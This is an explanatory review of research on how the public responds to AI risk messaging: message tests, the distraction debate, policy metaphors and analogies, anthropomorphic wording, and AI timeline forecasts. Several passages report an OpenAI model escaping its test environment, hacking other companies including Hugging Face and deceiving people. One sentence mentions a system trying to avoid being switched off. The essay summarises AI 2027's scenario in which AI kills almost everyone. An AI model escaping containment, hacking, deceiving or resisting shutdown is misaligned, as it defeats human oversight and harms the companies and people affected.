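Existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups. It did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of six. The mental health message that did so badly was about an AI that seemed like a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt reality. The other two mental health messages averaged zero.

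Each message appeared about 3,500 times across 1,063 people answering 15 questions each, so chance is unlikely to explain large differences between individual messages. But each theme had only three messages. If one badly written message can lower the mental health theme's overall result, three weak ones could do the same for existential risk. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few of the many possible messages.

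The results also fit the paper's title less neatly than its conclusion suggests. Weapons of mass destruction are a catastrophic threat, yet they scored higher than inequality and mental health, which affect people now. The paper suggests that current concerns about global security raised the score. If so, a catastrophic message can do fairly well when the news makes it seem plausible. The test took place almost a year before Coxon resigned and OpenAI's agents hacked another company, so extinction might score differently today.

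The ranking is also relative, so one theme would come last even if all six persuaded people to act. Participants only predicted what they would do, and nobody counted signatures or letters. For a campaign that needs a few thousand committed volunteers, the average person's response may matter less than that of the minority most moved by an extinction message.

Seismic had also surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland) in June 2025. AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. When asked about AI specifically, 57% were concerned about its effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Trippenbach and colleagues also cite polls, including Seismic's, in which around 60% worried about loss of control. Loss of control therefore seems to concern about as many people as jobs do when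 they can express several worries, but fewer pick it when they have to choose what would make them act.

The researchers used the same survey to look for the people easiest to mobilise. Participants placed themselves between pairs of opposing statements, and a clustering program sorted them into 20 groups by their answers. The paper recommends two of them. Tech-Positive Urbanites use AI a lot but are twice as likely as average to think it could soon do almost all of their job. World Guardians are older and wealthier, and worry about society more than their own work. Both groups are more politically active than average, but the researchers picked them partly for that reason, so it is not evidence that AI messages make people active.

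### Do the three explanations hold up?

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction fail to mobilise people. One comes from terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people anxious and that they defend themselves by clinging to their existing worldview. A slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" may therefore catch people's attention but lead them to dismiss the message. However, messages about weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind, and they did better than extinction warnings. Messages about children did better too, and when focus groups discussed that theme, participants repeatedly mentioned teenagers who had died by suicide after using chatbots.

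Their second reason is that people underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every six months becomes about 1,000 times as large in five years, but most people would guess a much smaller increase. The researchers argue that *AI 2027* feels unrealistic to readers who don't grasp how quickly AI systems that improve AI could advance. They didn't check whether participants who understood exponential growth better found extinction messages more persuasive, which would have helped test this explanation. People who underestimate the growth of AI should also underestimate how soon it could take their jobs, yet job loss was the most persuasive theme.

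The remaining reason is the self-reference effect: people remember information better when they can relate it to themselves. Most people can draw on their own experience of work or childhood, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover. This explanation fits the overall ranking best, and the experiments with personalised stories also suggest that a personal connection matters.

Some of Seismic's other results are harder to reconcile with the idea that a message needs to be about the listener. People aged 65 and over with adult children responded most strongly to the messages about jobs and about children, though many must be retired. Non-parents ranked the messages about children second. World Guardians worry about AI though they feel their own jobs are fairly safe. People may be thinking of their families, or they may simply care about others, in which case a message does not need to be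 about them.

The data therefore fit parts of the explanations but don't test any of them. A test would keep the subject the same and change one feature, for example by describing the same AI disaster with and without a reference to the reader's town. The summary in Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* presents the message test as validating the paper's findings, but the limitations section calls the use of these theories "inferential" and acknowledges that there is no direct experimental evidence for them in the case of AI.

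The researchers also use Google searches as evidence. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed low between 2021 and 2025, with a peak in May 2023, when leading AI researchers signed the statement on extinction risk. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when they rose after news of a 16-year-old's suicide. The researchers take this to mean that people respond more to present harms. But this compares the response to an event with the response to a warning, so it does not show how people would respond to an actual incident of AI escaping control. The researchers also say the film *The Day After* changed opinion about nuclear war because many people in 1983 still remembered bombed cities. That explanation supports the idea that personal experience matters, but makes it less likely that thoughts of death were what put people off.

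All the authors work for organisations with an interest in the answer. Two are at Seismic, which also funds creators, one is at the campaign agency Blue State and one is at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. The paper names no outside funder. Its stated goal is to mobilise the public, and its advice to avoid talking about extinction is a campaign strategy, not a judgment that the risk is small. The authors hope that anger about chatbots and jobs will lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks, but they admit that politicians might stop at age restrictions for chatbots. Their result goes against the safety movement's best-known message, and it is perhaps more credible because they share the movement's fears. However, they designed both sets of messages that were compared.

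### Fearful and hopeful articles

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* describes an experiment with 1,200 Americans that tested whether tone matters in messages about AI catastrophe. Johanna Roniger ran the study for her master's dissertation at Oxford, and Lightspeed Grants, which has funded work on existential risk, paid for much of it. She randomly assigned participants to a comparison group or to one of three articles, all of which explained that powerful AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One article covered only the risks, one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

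The fearful article raised people's sense of the risk most, followed by the mixed article and then the hopeful one. Of those who read the fearful article, 9% rated existential risk from AI as extremely high, compared with 2% of the comparison group, and they were a third as likely to rate it extremely low. Readers found the fearful article less credible, so it might have had an even larger effect if they had trusted it more.

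All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were not statistically significant. Nevertheless, the effective altruism forum where Roniger published her results automatically generated a summary stating that a hopeful appeal "creates greater support for AI regulation". Readers who felt more fear supported regulation more, as did those who thought regulation would work. The fearful article was the most effective at increasing support for a six-month pause in development, while readers who felt more hope supported a pause less.

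These results fit the complaint of the AI in Context viewer who felt dread and wanted practical steps. Fear may make people want something done, but they also need to believe that it would help. However, Roniger measured people's fear and their belief in regulation after they had read the article, and did not randomly assign either. People who already favoured regulation may have been more likely to say that it would work.

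Otto of the Existential Risk Observatory pointed out that the differences between articles may also come from something other than tone, because there was only one article for each tone. Roniger wrote that she had tested too many things without solid hypotheses, and she told Otto that she found it hard to make firm recommendations from this study alone.

Roniger's results do not contradict Seismic's. An article about catastrophe can raise support for regulation compared with no article and still be less effective than a message about jobs. Roniger had no article about jobs, and Seismic had no comparison group, so neither study shows how much more a campaign would gain by switching from catastrophe to jobs. People who read Roniger's fearful or hopeful article were also slightly more likely to say they would look for more information or talk about the risks in the next six months. Neither study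 came closer than that to measuring action. The count of emails from Siliconversations' video did measure action, but without a comparison group.

### From present harms to future catastrophe

A campaign doesn't have to choose between jobs and extinction if it can use one to introduce the other. In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious tried this with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. It held two rounds of dial tests, in which people turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that a message in four parts worked with all of these groups:

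1. The script begins with current problems, such as jobs, data centres, harm to children and loss of privacy.
2. It then describes how an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. One target was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
3. It moves on to future dangers, including people using AI to cause a catastrophe or gain control over others, and AI that threatens humans by itself.
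4. It ends with specific policies, such as government testing, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis.

The July script quoted warnings from Elon Musk, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei to make catastrophe believable. Liberals found them fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the warnings with the Hugging Face story, and participants stopped seeing the future dangers as implausible. Most had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

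The firm changed other parts of the script between the rounds. The August version admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. Some of the improvement may have come from these changes. Both rounds started with present concerns, and the firm does not report testing the parts in a different order. The tests give some evidence that a real incident persuades people better than an executive's warning, but very little evidence that present harms have to come first.

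In the first round, people supported the six policies whether or not they were worried about future catastrophe, so a campaign for those policies may not need to mention it. Mentioning catastrophe might make people care more or support stronger measures, but the report on the tests includes no measure of either. Conservatives accepted specific rules more readily than "more regulation", and some conservative men worried that China would not hold back if the United States did. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules.

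Engagious does not name a client or give the number of participants. It also tested an opposing, optimistic script and concluded that its arguments were weak, including the idea of AI as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. The report does not show whether people who believe those arguments helped write them. Focus groups are useful for learning which words people object to and what a story reminds them of, in this case *Terminator*, *2001* and *Star Trek*. They cannot measure what share of conservatives would agree, because they are small and unrepresentative, and participants hear each other's reactions.

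### Whether extinction stories distract from present harms

Some critics think talk of extinction does damage even if it persuades people. In a 2023 editorial, the editors of the journal *Nature* wrote, "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive," and called for serious discussion of the harms that AI was already causing. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public discusses risk, quotes the editorial and disputes it. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts a similar warning from Britain's House of Lords that exaggerated fears about human survival must not distract policymakers from nearer problems, such as cyberattacks and disinformation. An expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* suggested that such distraction might happen because vivid stories about superintelligence are easy to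 talk about, which does not mean that superintelligence is the greatest risk.

One version of the charge is that talk of extinction makes AI seem more powerful, which attracts investment and draws attention away from AI's present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT prompted both the investment and the fear. It also questions whether more investment would necessarily distract anyone from present harms, but accepts that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract people from them.

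Another version is that ordinary people might worry less about bias or job losses after reading about the end of the world. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in total. They registered their hypotheses beforehand. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans, the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

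Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, except for a comparison group that saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not style. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed these ratings compared with no headlines. The p-values account for the large number of hypotheses tested, and a value below 0.05 is usually considered statistically significant.

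| Rating | Experiment and scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
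| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The only result pointing towards distraction came from the second experiment, where people who had read about existential risk thought immediate harms would have less impact. That result narrowly missed statistical significance, and the larger third experiment did not replicate it. Participants in every group also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. The evidence is therefore against a large distraction effect on readers, though the paper's title is worded more strongly than its conclusion that there is no "consistent evidence" of one.

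Ratings are an imperfect measure of distraction. As in the polls, people can rate every risk highly, but distraction is about which risk gets their limited time. Hoes and Gilardi also collected rankings and asked people to sign a petition, which would better test priorities, but the article bases its conclusion on the three ratings. The study also covers only a single set of headlines, not months of videos.

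Since then, fear of extinction does not seem to have crowded out the public's other fears. Over a year in which warnings of AI catastrophe reached a mass audience, the share of American workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete rose seven points to 27% (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*), though it might have risen even more without the warnings.

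Hoes and Gilardi did not study policymakers, the group the House of Lords was worried about. A newspaper has limited pages, a parliamentary committee has limited hearings, and a foundation that funds research on rogue AI cannot spend the same money on research into biased hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, also notes that the experiments do not settle what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. To find out, researchers could compare hearings, news coverage and grants before and after extinction became a prominent topic. They would also have to check whether total attention to AI had grown, since present harms could get a smaller share of it and still get more attention than before.

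Some critics think the choice between present and future harms is too narrow. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither category adequately describes the harms AI could cause in poorer countries, and cites misinformation campaigns in Kenya that predate today's language models. The polls and experiments on AI messages described here offer no evidence on this, since they all took place in the United States or Europe.

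## How metaphors and analogies shape views of AI policy

Metaphors and analogies can act as frames for policy. By drawing attention to some features of AI, they suggest what the problem is, and the problem suggests what to do about it. Debates about data already work this way. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a review by Matthijs Maas, describes four common comparisons:

- If data is oil, it belongs to whoever extracts it, and countries will compete for it.
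- If data is sunlight, everyone should share it, and individual privacy matters less.
- If data is a public utility, governments should invest in it and create institutions to look after it.
- If data is labour, companies owe something to the people who produce it.

All four comparisons describe the same data, and each also leaves something out. People who think of data as oil are unlikely to ask where it came from before a company collected it, or whether the company took it unfairly.

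A one-word metaphor can imply several claims at once. *Narrative Frames* (Stone, 2026) builds on the work of George Lakoff and Mark Johnson, who noticed that English speakers talk about arguments as if they were wars. They attack a point, defend a position and win or lose. Lakoff and Johnson called these further comparisons entailments. Calling AI development a race likewise implies, without argument, that it has a finish line, rivals and a prize.

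### Where comparisons enter policy

Maas describes five stages at which metaphors can affect what happens to a technology:

1. **Invention.** In the early 2000s, the phrase "computer on wheels" may have helped to keep engineers and investors interested in electric cars after General Motors cancelled its EV1.
2. **Research.** The comparison between software code and legal text encouraged legal scholars to study what code does to society.
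3. **The political agenda.** Campaigns against blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines gained support by stressing the injuries these weapons cause. The same approach has done less for the campaign against "killer robots".
4. **Policymaking.** Early debates about nanotechnology borrowed heavily from asbestos and genetically modified organisms.
5. **Legislation and court cases.** People suing the makers of image generators have called these systems collage tools that store compressed copies of other people's pictures. Others prefer to compare them to an art inspector who measures every picture and keeps none, which would make a copyright claim much weaker.

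These are mostly case histories, so it is hard to tell how much the metaphors mattered. For over a decade, the US military described the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict like land, sea, air and space. Maas links this to the military's larger role in cybersecurity and the creation of US Cyber Command. But the military may have chosen the word because it already wanted a larger role.

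The review lists 55 analogies for AI in five groups and gives the policy concerns that each tends to raise.

| What the analogy describes | Examples | A concern that one example raises |
|---|---|---|
| What AI is | Brain, alien, black box, software | Black box: nobody can explain or answer for its decisions |
| How AI works | Agent, evolutionary process, autocomplete | Agent: it may respond to incentives in harmful ways |
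| How people relate to AI | Tool, animal, slave, mirror | Animal: who is liable for what it does |
| What people use AI for | Adviser, judge, weapon, electricity | Electricity: how its benefits spread through the economy |
| What side effects AI has | Pollutant, usurper of human decisions | Pollutant: it makes online information less reliable |

Some of the 55 are not really metaphors. "Labour substitute" and "driver of global catastrophic or existential risk" are claims about what AI does. Evidence could show whether they are right, but it could not do that for "AI is an alien". Maas includes both kinds because both direct attention, but a critic would be wrong to dismiss talk of existential risk as "just a metaphor".

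The policy concerns in the list come from Maas's reading of the literature. The list shows which conclusions an analogy makes easy to draw, but not how many officials have drawn them or how often people use each analogy.

Stone wanted a more consistent way to find metaphors in speeches, articles and policy documents, because researchers tend to invent new categories for every study. One study calls a metaphor "conflict", another "battle" and a third "war", although the labels mean much the same thing. Stone grouped 685 metaphors from the MetaNet database by hand, then compared the groups with 82 studies of political language. This produced 49 frames, with 22 main frames and 27 variants. The race, for example, is a variant of the journey.

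The paper examines two of these frames in detail, war and race. The war frame presents an issue as a struggle against an enemy that one side must win. It can unite people around an urgent problem, but it also makes compromise look like weakness and extreme measures look reasonable. The race frame also involves rivals, but they compete under rules and speed matters most. "Arms race" combines the enemy from the war frame with the race frame's emphasis on speed.

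Stone's method would let researchers compare, for example, how AI companies and safety groups talk. However, the paper does not test whether two people would put the same phrase in the same category, and some of its examples are doubtful. It counts "deploying AI safety" as war language, but "deploy" is also an ordinary software term. The metaphors also come from politics in general, so the list of 49 frames does not show which ones are common in debates about AI.

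### One AI system and four analogies

Maas suggests asking which features a metaphor emphasizes, which it hides and what rules it implies. The table applies these questions to four analogies for a hypothetical company's new AI system, which can write software, find security flaws and plan laboratory experiments.

| The system is like… | Rule this suggests | Likeness that supports the rule | Difference that breaks it |
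|---|---|---|---|
| A nuclear weapon | Only licensed developers may build it, under international inspection | It could contribute to a catastrophe, and few organisations can build one | Anyone who obtains its files can copy them, and most of its uses are peaceful |
| A new medicine | The company may not sell it until trials show that it is safe enough | Its makers cannot predict all its effects from the design | It has no single intended use, and it can do harm before it goes on sale |
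| An entry in a race | The government should help the company to go faster | Companies and countries compete, and a lead brings money and power | There is no agreed finish line, and one competitor's accident could hurt everyone |
| An ordinary tool | Existing law is enough, and the user is responsible | It carries out tasks that people give it | It can choose its own steps, including ones the user did not want |

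People who worry about extinction often compare AI to nuclear weapons. The 2023 statement on AI risk put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A 2026 bill in Congress would ban superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work) and includes nuclear-style penalties. If AI is like biological weapons, as CGP Grey suggests, policy would need to contain the system as well as control who builds it.

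Even people who accept the nuclear analogy can disagree about the remedy. A government that fears a rival's bomb may propose a treaty or try to build its own bomb first. Proposals for an international AI organisation also use analogies. Modelling it on the International Atomic Energy Agency suggests that AI is dangerous and needs inspection, while modelling it on the physics laboratory CERN suggests that countries should share AI research.

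Before a US Senate committee in May 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for a safety review like the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines before companies deploy AI widely. The policies in Engagious's dial tests also resemble the rules for medicines because they include government testing and mandatory incident reports, though the firm's summary does not mention medicine.

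Requiring approval before sale protects the public only from harms that occur after the sale. The Institute for Law & AI raises this objection in its review to treating AI as any kind of product, because product rules can miss risks during development. For example, no rule about sales would have stopped OpenAI's agents from escaping their test environment. A government that likes the medical analogy could still regulate testing, much as it regulates laboratories that handle dangerous viruses, but it would then be using a different analogy.

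Supporters of faster development often describe AI as a race. The Trump administration called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and the industry's paid influencers used the same image to warn about China. Tristan Harris instead uses "arms race" to argue that the competitors need an agreement. The metaphor fits both arguments, since a runner in a dangerous race can try to win it or ask the organisers to stop it. Stone points out that it leaves out what happens after the race, such as who benefits from the winner's technology and who has to live with its effects.

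People who think others exaggerate AI's abilities often call it a tool, and the argument that AI is a "normal technology" develops this view further. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) suggest that "tool" may be more accurate than "genie" or "god", partly because they worry that people trust AI too much. Soviet science also came to see computers as only "tools to think with", after Soviet philosophers in the 1950s rejected the idea that machines could resemble people. Maas reports that this drew researchers away from work on thinking machines, and that the Soviet Academy of Sciences did not recognise the term "AI" until 1987.

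An analogy used to support a proposed rule only has to fit in the respect that the rule depends on. For example, the rule that users are responsible for their tools depends on users being able to control what the tools do. It works well for a system that corrects spelling, but badly for one that a user leaves running overnight with internet access. People who argue about whether AI "is" a tool or a weapon may therefore be thinking of different systems, or different uses of the same system.

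### What the public compares AI to

Cheng and colleagues asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like…" with the best metaphor for how AI works. They recruited 12,933 people through Prolific, about 1,000 a month for 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024. The sample matched the US population on gender, ethnicity, education and age. To limit chatbot-written answers, the researchers disabled copying and pasting and removed answers that closely resembled ChatGPT's.

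That left 11,790 metaphors. A program grouped them by meaning, and the researchers merged its 50 groups into 20 types, which covered about 90% of the answers. The table shows 12 of the types and whether each one's share changed over the period.

| AI is like… | Share of answers | Change |
|---|---|---|
| A tool, such as a calculator or Swiss Army knife | 10% | No clear change |
| A brain | 10% | No clear change |
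| A search engine | 9% | Fell |
| An assistant | 8% | Rose |
| A robot | 8% | Rose |
| A computer | 7% | Fell |
| A child | 4% | Rose |
| Someone combining materials, such as a painter | 3% | Fell |
| A teacher | 3% | Rose |
| A friend | 2% | Rose |
| A god | 1% | Rose |
| A thief | 0.5% | No clear change |

The researchers also measured how human each metaphor made AI sound. They used a language model to judge whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it", as in "he is a teacher". The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% over the period. To measure warmth and competence, they compared the metaphors with lists of words that people associate with each. By this measure, warmth rose by 41% and competence fell by 8%.

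The cause of the change is unclear. Chatbots became better at conversation and more people used them, so people's metaphors may have come from their own experience rather than from anything they read or watched. The measure also captures language more than belief, since a person who says AI is like a teacher because it answers questions may not think it has a mind.

People who compared AI to a god or a brain trusted it more, and people who compared it to a thief trusted it less. Age, gender, ethnicity and use of AI explained 12% of the differences in trust, and adding the metaphors and the measures of human-likeness, warmth and competence raised this to 21%. The researchers do not claim to know whether the metaphors affect trust or whether people who already trust AI choose friendlier metaphors.

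Neither nuclear weapons nor races are among the 20 types, although both are common in political debate. This may be because people were asked how AI works, not what it could do to the world. Some answers do suggest danger, such as one comparing AI to "a tame wolf". The *Terminator* films appear under robots, and thieves stand for both plagiarism and lost jobs. Still, most people compare AI to things they know and use. A campaigner who compares AI to nuclear weapons is introducing a comparison that few of them would have thought of when asked how AI works.

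The survey ended before AI risk videos reached a mass audience in 2025, so it cannot show whether they changed the metaphors people use for AI. Asking the question again would be a fairly cheap way to find out.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known experiments on metaphors and policy are about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) first asked 28 people how to deal with a real wild beast or virus in a city. People wanted to capture the beast and then kill or cage it. For the virus, they wanted to find the source, develop a vaccine and teach people about hygiene. The psychologists predicted that people would suggest similar responses to crime when it was described as a beast or a virus.

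In the main experiment, 485 students read a short report about rising crime in a fictional city called Addison. Half read that crime was "a wild beast preying on" the city, and the other half read that it was "a virus infecting" the city. The crime figures were identical. When asked what Addison should do, 74% of the beast group suggested enforcement, such as more police or prisons, compared with 56% of the virus group. The rest mostly suggested social reforms, such as better schools. Most students said the statistics had influenced them more than any other part of the report, and only 3% named the metaphor.

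In a further experiment, changing only one word in the report, "beast" or "virus", gave almost the same result, 71% against 54%. In another, people thought of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report that contained neither word, and the difference disappeared. This suggests that the word matters only when people connect it with crime.

The position of the metaphor seemed to matter too. In one experiment, 40% of the beast group chose to investigate police or prisons before making a recommendation, compared with 22% of the virus group. The difference disappeared when the metaphor came in the last sentence instead of the first. In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), Thibodeau and Boroditsky found that the metaphors influenced even people who could not remember them.

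Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, could not reproduce the effect. They added a group that read "crime is a problem", and made a version of the report without other phrases that might support the metaphor, such as "defense systems have weakened". Two of their four experiments also asked people about policies before they read the report. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, but the metaphor made no detectable difference in any of the four experiments. The first three had only about 250 people each and could have missed a small effect, but the fourth had 1,026.

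Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that people saw one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch programmes, as closer to enforcement in 2011 but closer to social reform by 2014. They reclassified this answer and combined data from Steen and colleagues' largest experiment with data from a new one of their own. Under the new classification, 34.0% of the beast group and 29.6% of the virus group preferred enforcement. Under the old classification, the effect was in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

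Reclassifying an answer after a failed replication is a reason for caution, even when new survey evidence supports the change. A second new experiment is more convincing because it left out neighbourhood watch. Its 521 participants chose between more street patrols and better education, and 61.0% of the beast group chose patrols, compared with 53.4% of the virus group. That gap of about 8 points is less than half the original one and much smaller than the 22-point gap between Republicans and Democrats in the same experiment. The 2011 paper, by contrast, had said that a metaphor could matter more than party.

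*A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* (Christmann and Göhring, 2016) tested 115 people, mostly students, and reported a successful replication, but its result is similarly uncertain. The effect was statistically significant only when the analysis left out the answers that mixed enforcement and reform equally, about a quarter of the total, and only with a test that looked for an effect in the predicted direction alone. Even without those answers, a test for a difference in either direction would have narrowly missed significance.

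The evidence therefore favours a small effect that is easy to miss over a large effect or none. The size of the effect may also depend on which policies people are choosing between. Enforcement and reform are both familiar ways to deal with crime, so a metaphor only has to shift people's preference between them. Many people have no settled opinion on licences, treaties or liability for AI, so a metaphor could influence them more. But it could also influence them less, because someone who has never heard of an inspection agency for AI will not think of one just because an article mentions nuclear weapons.

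The metaphors in experiments may be milder than those in real debates. *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017), a review of 109 studies, compared experiments with studies that analyse political language, and found that the metaphors in the language studies were typically more negative and extreme. An experiment that uses a beast metaphor in one sentence about an invented city is therefore weak evidence of how a film about the end of humanity might affect its viewers.

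### Whether human-like wording matters

Some metaphors for AI are so common that people hardly notice them, as when journalists write that a chatbot "thinks", "decides" or "hallucinates". Critics such as Emily Bender object that these words suggest experiences and abilities the system does not have. Such wording could make people trust or fear AI too much, and many guides for writers advise against it.

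*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms changes people's views of it. Between January and May 2026, the researchers recruited Americans through Prolific, who each read three articles totalling seven or eight pages. The articles covered either large language models, the technology behind chatbots, or the recommendation systems that choose what people see on sites such as YouTube. The researchers edited real, neutral explainers into two versions. One said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other said that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

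A separate group read unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI. The researchers used this "Doomsday" condition to check whether reading could change opinions at all in a single session. They excluded people who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right, which left 815 of the original 900. Of these, 718 took part in the comparison of wording and 97 read the Doomsday articles.

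All participants answered questions before and after reading about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of it, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, how well safety tests work and whether AI is good for society. For each of the 13 resulting measures, Hou and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit two explanations. A factor of 5 in favour of no effect means the data are five times as likely if the wording made no difference as if it did. Unlike an ordinary significance test, this can distinguish evidence of no effect from a lack of evidence.

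When the results for both technologies were combined, the evidence favoured no effect of human-like wording on 12 of the 13 measures. It was inconclusive on the other, which asked whether AI will be as good as human teachers. The plainly worded articles about recommendation systems also made it clearer that companies use the systems to influence people, but their readers did not hold companies noticeably more responsible for harm.

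The results are less certain for language models alone. The evidence favoured no effect on seven measures, was inconclusive on five and weakly supported an effect on one, which concerned teachers. One of the inconclusive measures was belief about loss of control, which matters most for AI risk explainers. The study gives good evidence against a large effect of wording on that belief but does not rule out a small one for language models.

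The articles about danger made readers more negative about AI's effect on society (Bayes factor above 147,000) and less confident in safety tests (Bayes factor about 37). Readers' views on whether users or developers were responsible for harm did not seem to change, nor did their overall view of whether AI would replace human work. Even after several pages about catastrophe, the evidence on whether they became more worried about losing control was again inconclusive, though the group of 97 may have been too small to show a change.

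The result about society is the stronger of the two positive results because the question was the same before and after, which makes a change easy to interpret. The questions about safety tests were different each time, and everyone answered the two sets in the same order. If the second set invited more pessimistic answers, confidence would seem to fall even if nobody had changed their mind. This problem affects the result for the articles about danger, which compares readers only with their own earlier answers, but not the comparison of wording, where both groups answered the same questions.

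One of those articles said that AI "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". The study cannot show whether this comparison had any effect, because the article also made many other claims about danger. To find out, researchers would have to test the same article with and without the nuclear analogy. They would also need to ask people about policies such as licences or a treaty, since none of the study's 13 measures covered views on what the government should do.

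The researchers also tested whether readers start using human-like language themselves. Participants described a picture of someone talking to a chatbot, and a language model counted the human-like phrases. People used more of them after reading about danger, but the evidence is thin. The paper calls a Bayes factor of 2.7 "strong" evidence here and a factor of 2.9 "weak" elsewhere. The human-like and plain versions of the neutral articles did not differ clearly in their effect on people's writing.

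These results weaken one reason to avoid human-like language, the worry that a single article or video will mislead people by saying that AI "thinks". Replacing every "decides" with "produces an output" is unlikely to change readers' opinions about AI. What the article claims probably matters much more. The experiment does not affect a second reason, which is accuracy. "The model gave a false answer" is still a better description than "the model hallucinated" if the writer does not mean that the model saw something. However, avoiding human-like language can make writing less clear, because "the system tried to avoid being switched off" is much easier to follow than a sentence that doesn't mention intention.

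Critics of human-like language may worry more about the effects of years of exposure to it. Hou and colleagues leave open whether such exposure matters, and note that even a small effect could be important across a very large audience. Their participants had probably seen thousands of sentences describing AI as thinking and deciding before the study began, so a few pages of plain wording may have come too late to make a difference. The rise in human-like metaphors that Cheng and colleagues measured is consistent with a gradual effect, but growing use of chatbots could explain it equally well.

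The crime experiments suggest one way a metaphor's effect could build up. If a metaphor influences what people look up next, as it did when participants chose whether to look up police or schools, their next article or video may repeat it, and a recommendation system could then supply more of the same. This is a guess based on an experiment with 178 people, and the main effect in that line of research later shrank. To test it, researchers would need to show similar groups different wording in their feeds for several months, record how much they used chatbots, and then compare their beliefs and the policies they support.

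## How forecasts of AI timelines turn into popular dates

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Careful forecasters spread their probabilities over many years, but a title or headline has room for only one year. *AI 2027* is the best-known example, and enough of the work behind it is public to show what the year in the title meant, how others repeated it and how well the scenario has held up so far.

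### From a spread of probabilities to one year

As an invented example, suppose a forecaster gives these chances for the year when AI first matches the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work.

| Year | Chance in that year | Chance by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 16% | 21% |
| 2028 | 14% | 35% |
| 2029 | 11% | 46% |
| 2030 | 9% | 55% |
| 2031 | 7% | 62% |
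| Later or never | 38% | |

The most likely single year, or mode, is 2027. But the chance that such AI will exist by the end of 2027 is only 21%, so the forecaster thinks it probably won't. The median, the year by which the chance reaches 50%, is 2030. A journalist could give readers very different impressions by accurately reporting that 2027 is the most likely year, that there is an even chance by 2030, or that there is a 38% chance such AI won't exist by the end of 2031.

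Mixing these measures can also make a forecast appear to change when it hasn't. If one article quotes the mode and another quotes the median a year later, the predicted date seems to slip by three years.

In AI forecasts, the median often comes later than the mode because many things could cause a long delay. Soon after publishing *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project gave the example of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest, each with a 30% chance. A story made up of the most likely events would leave out all three, but if they are independent, there is a 66% chance that at least one happens.

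### What *AI 2027* forecast

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) called it "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade, but warned that much of the scenario was guesswork. In the story, AI takes over coding at a fictional company called OpenBrain in early 2027 and far surpasses humans at everything by the end of that year. In one ending, the company slows down and keeps its AI under control. In the other, which Kokotajlo and colleagues thought more likely, AI kills almost everyone in 2030.

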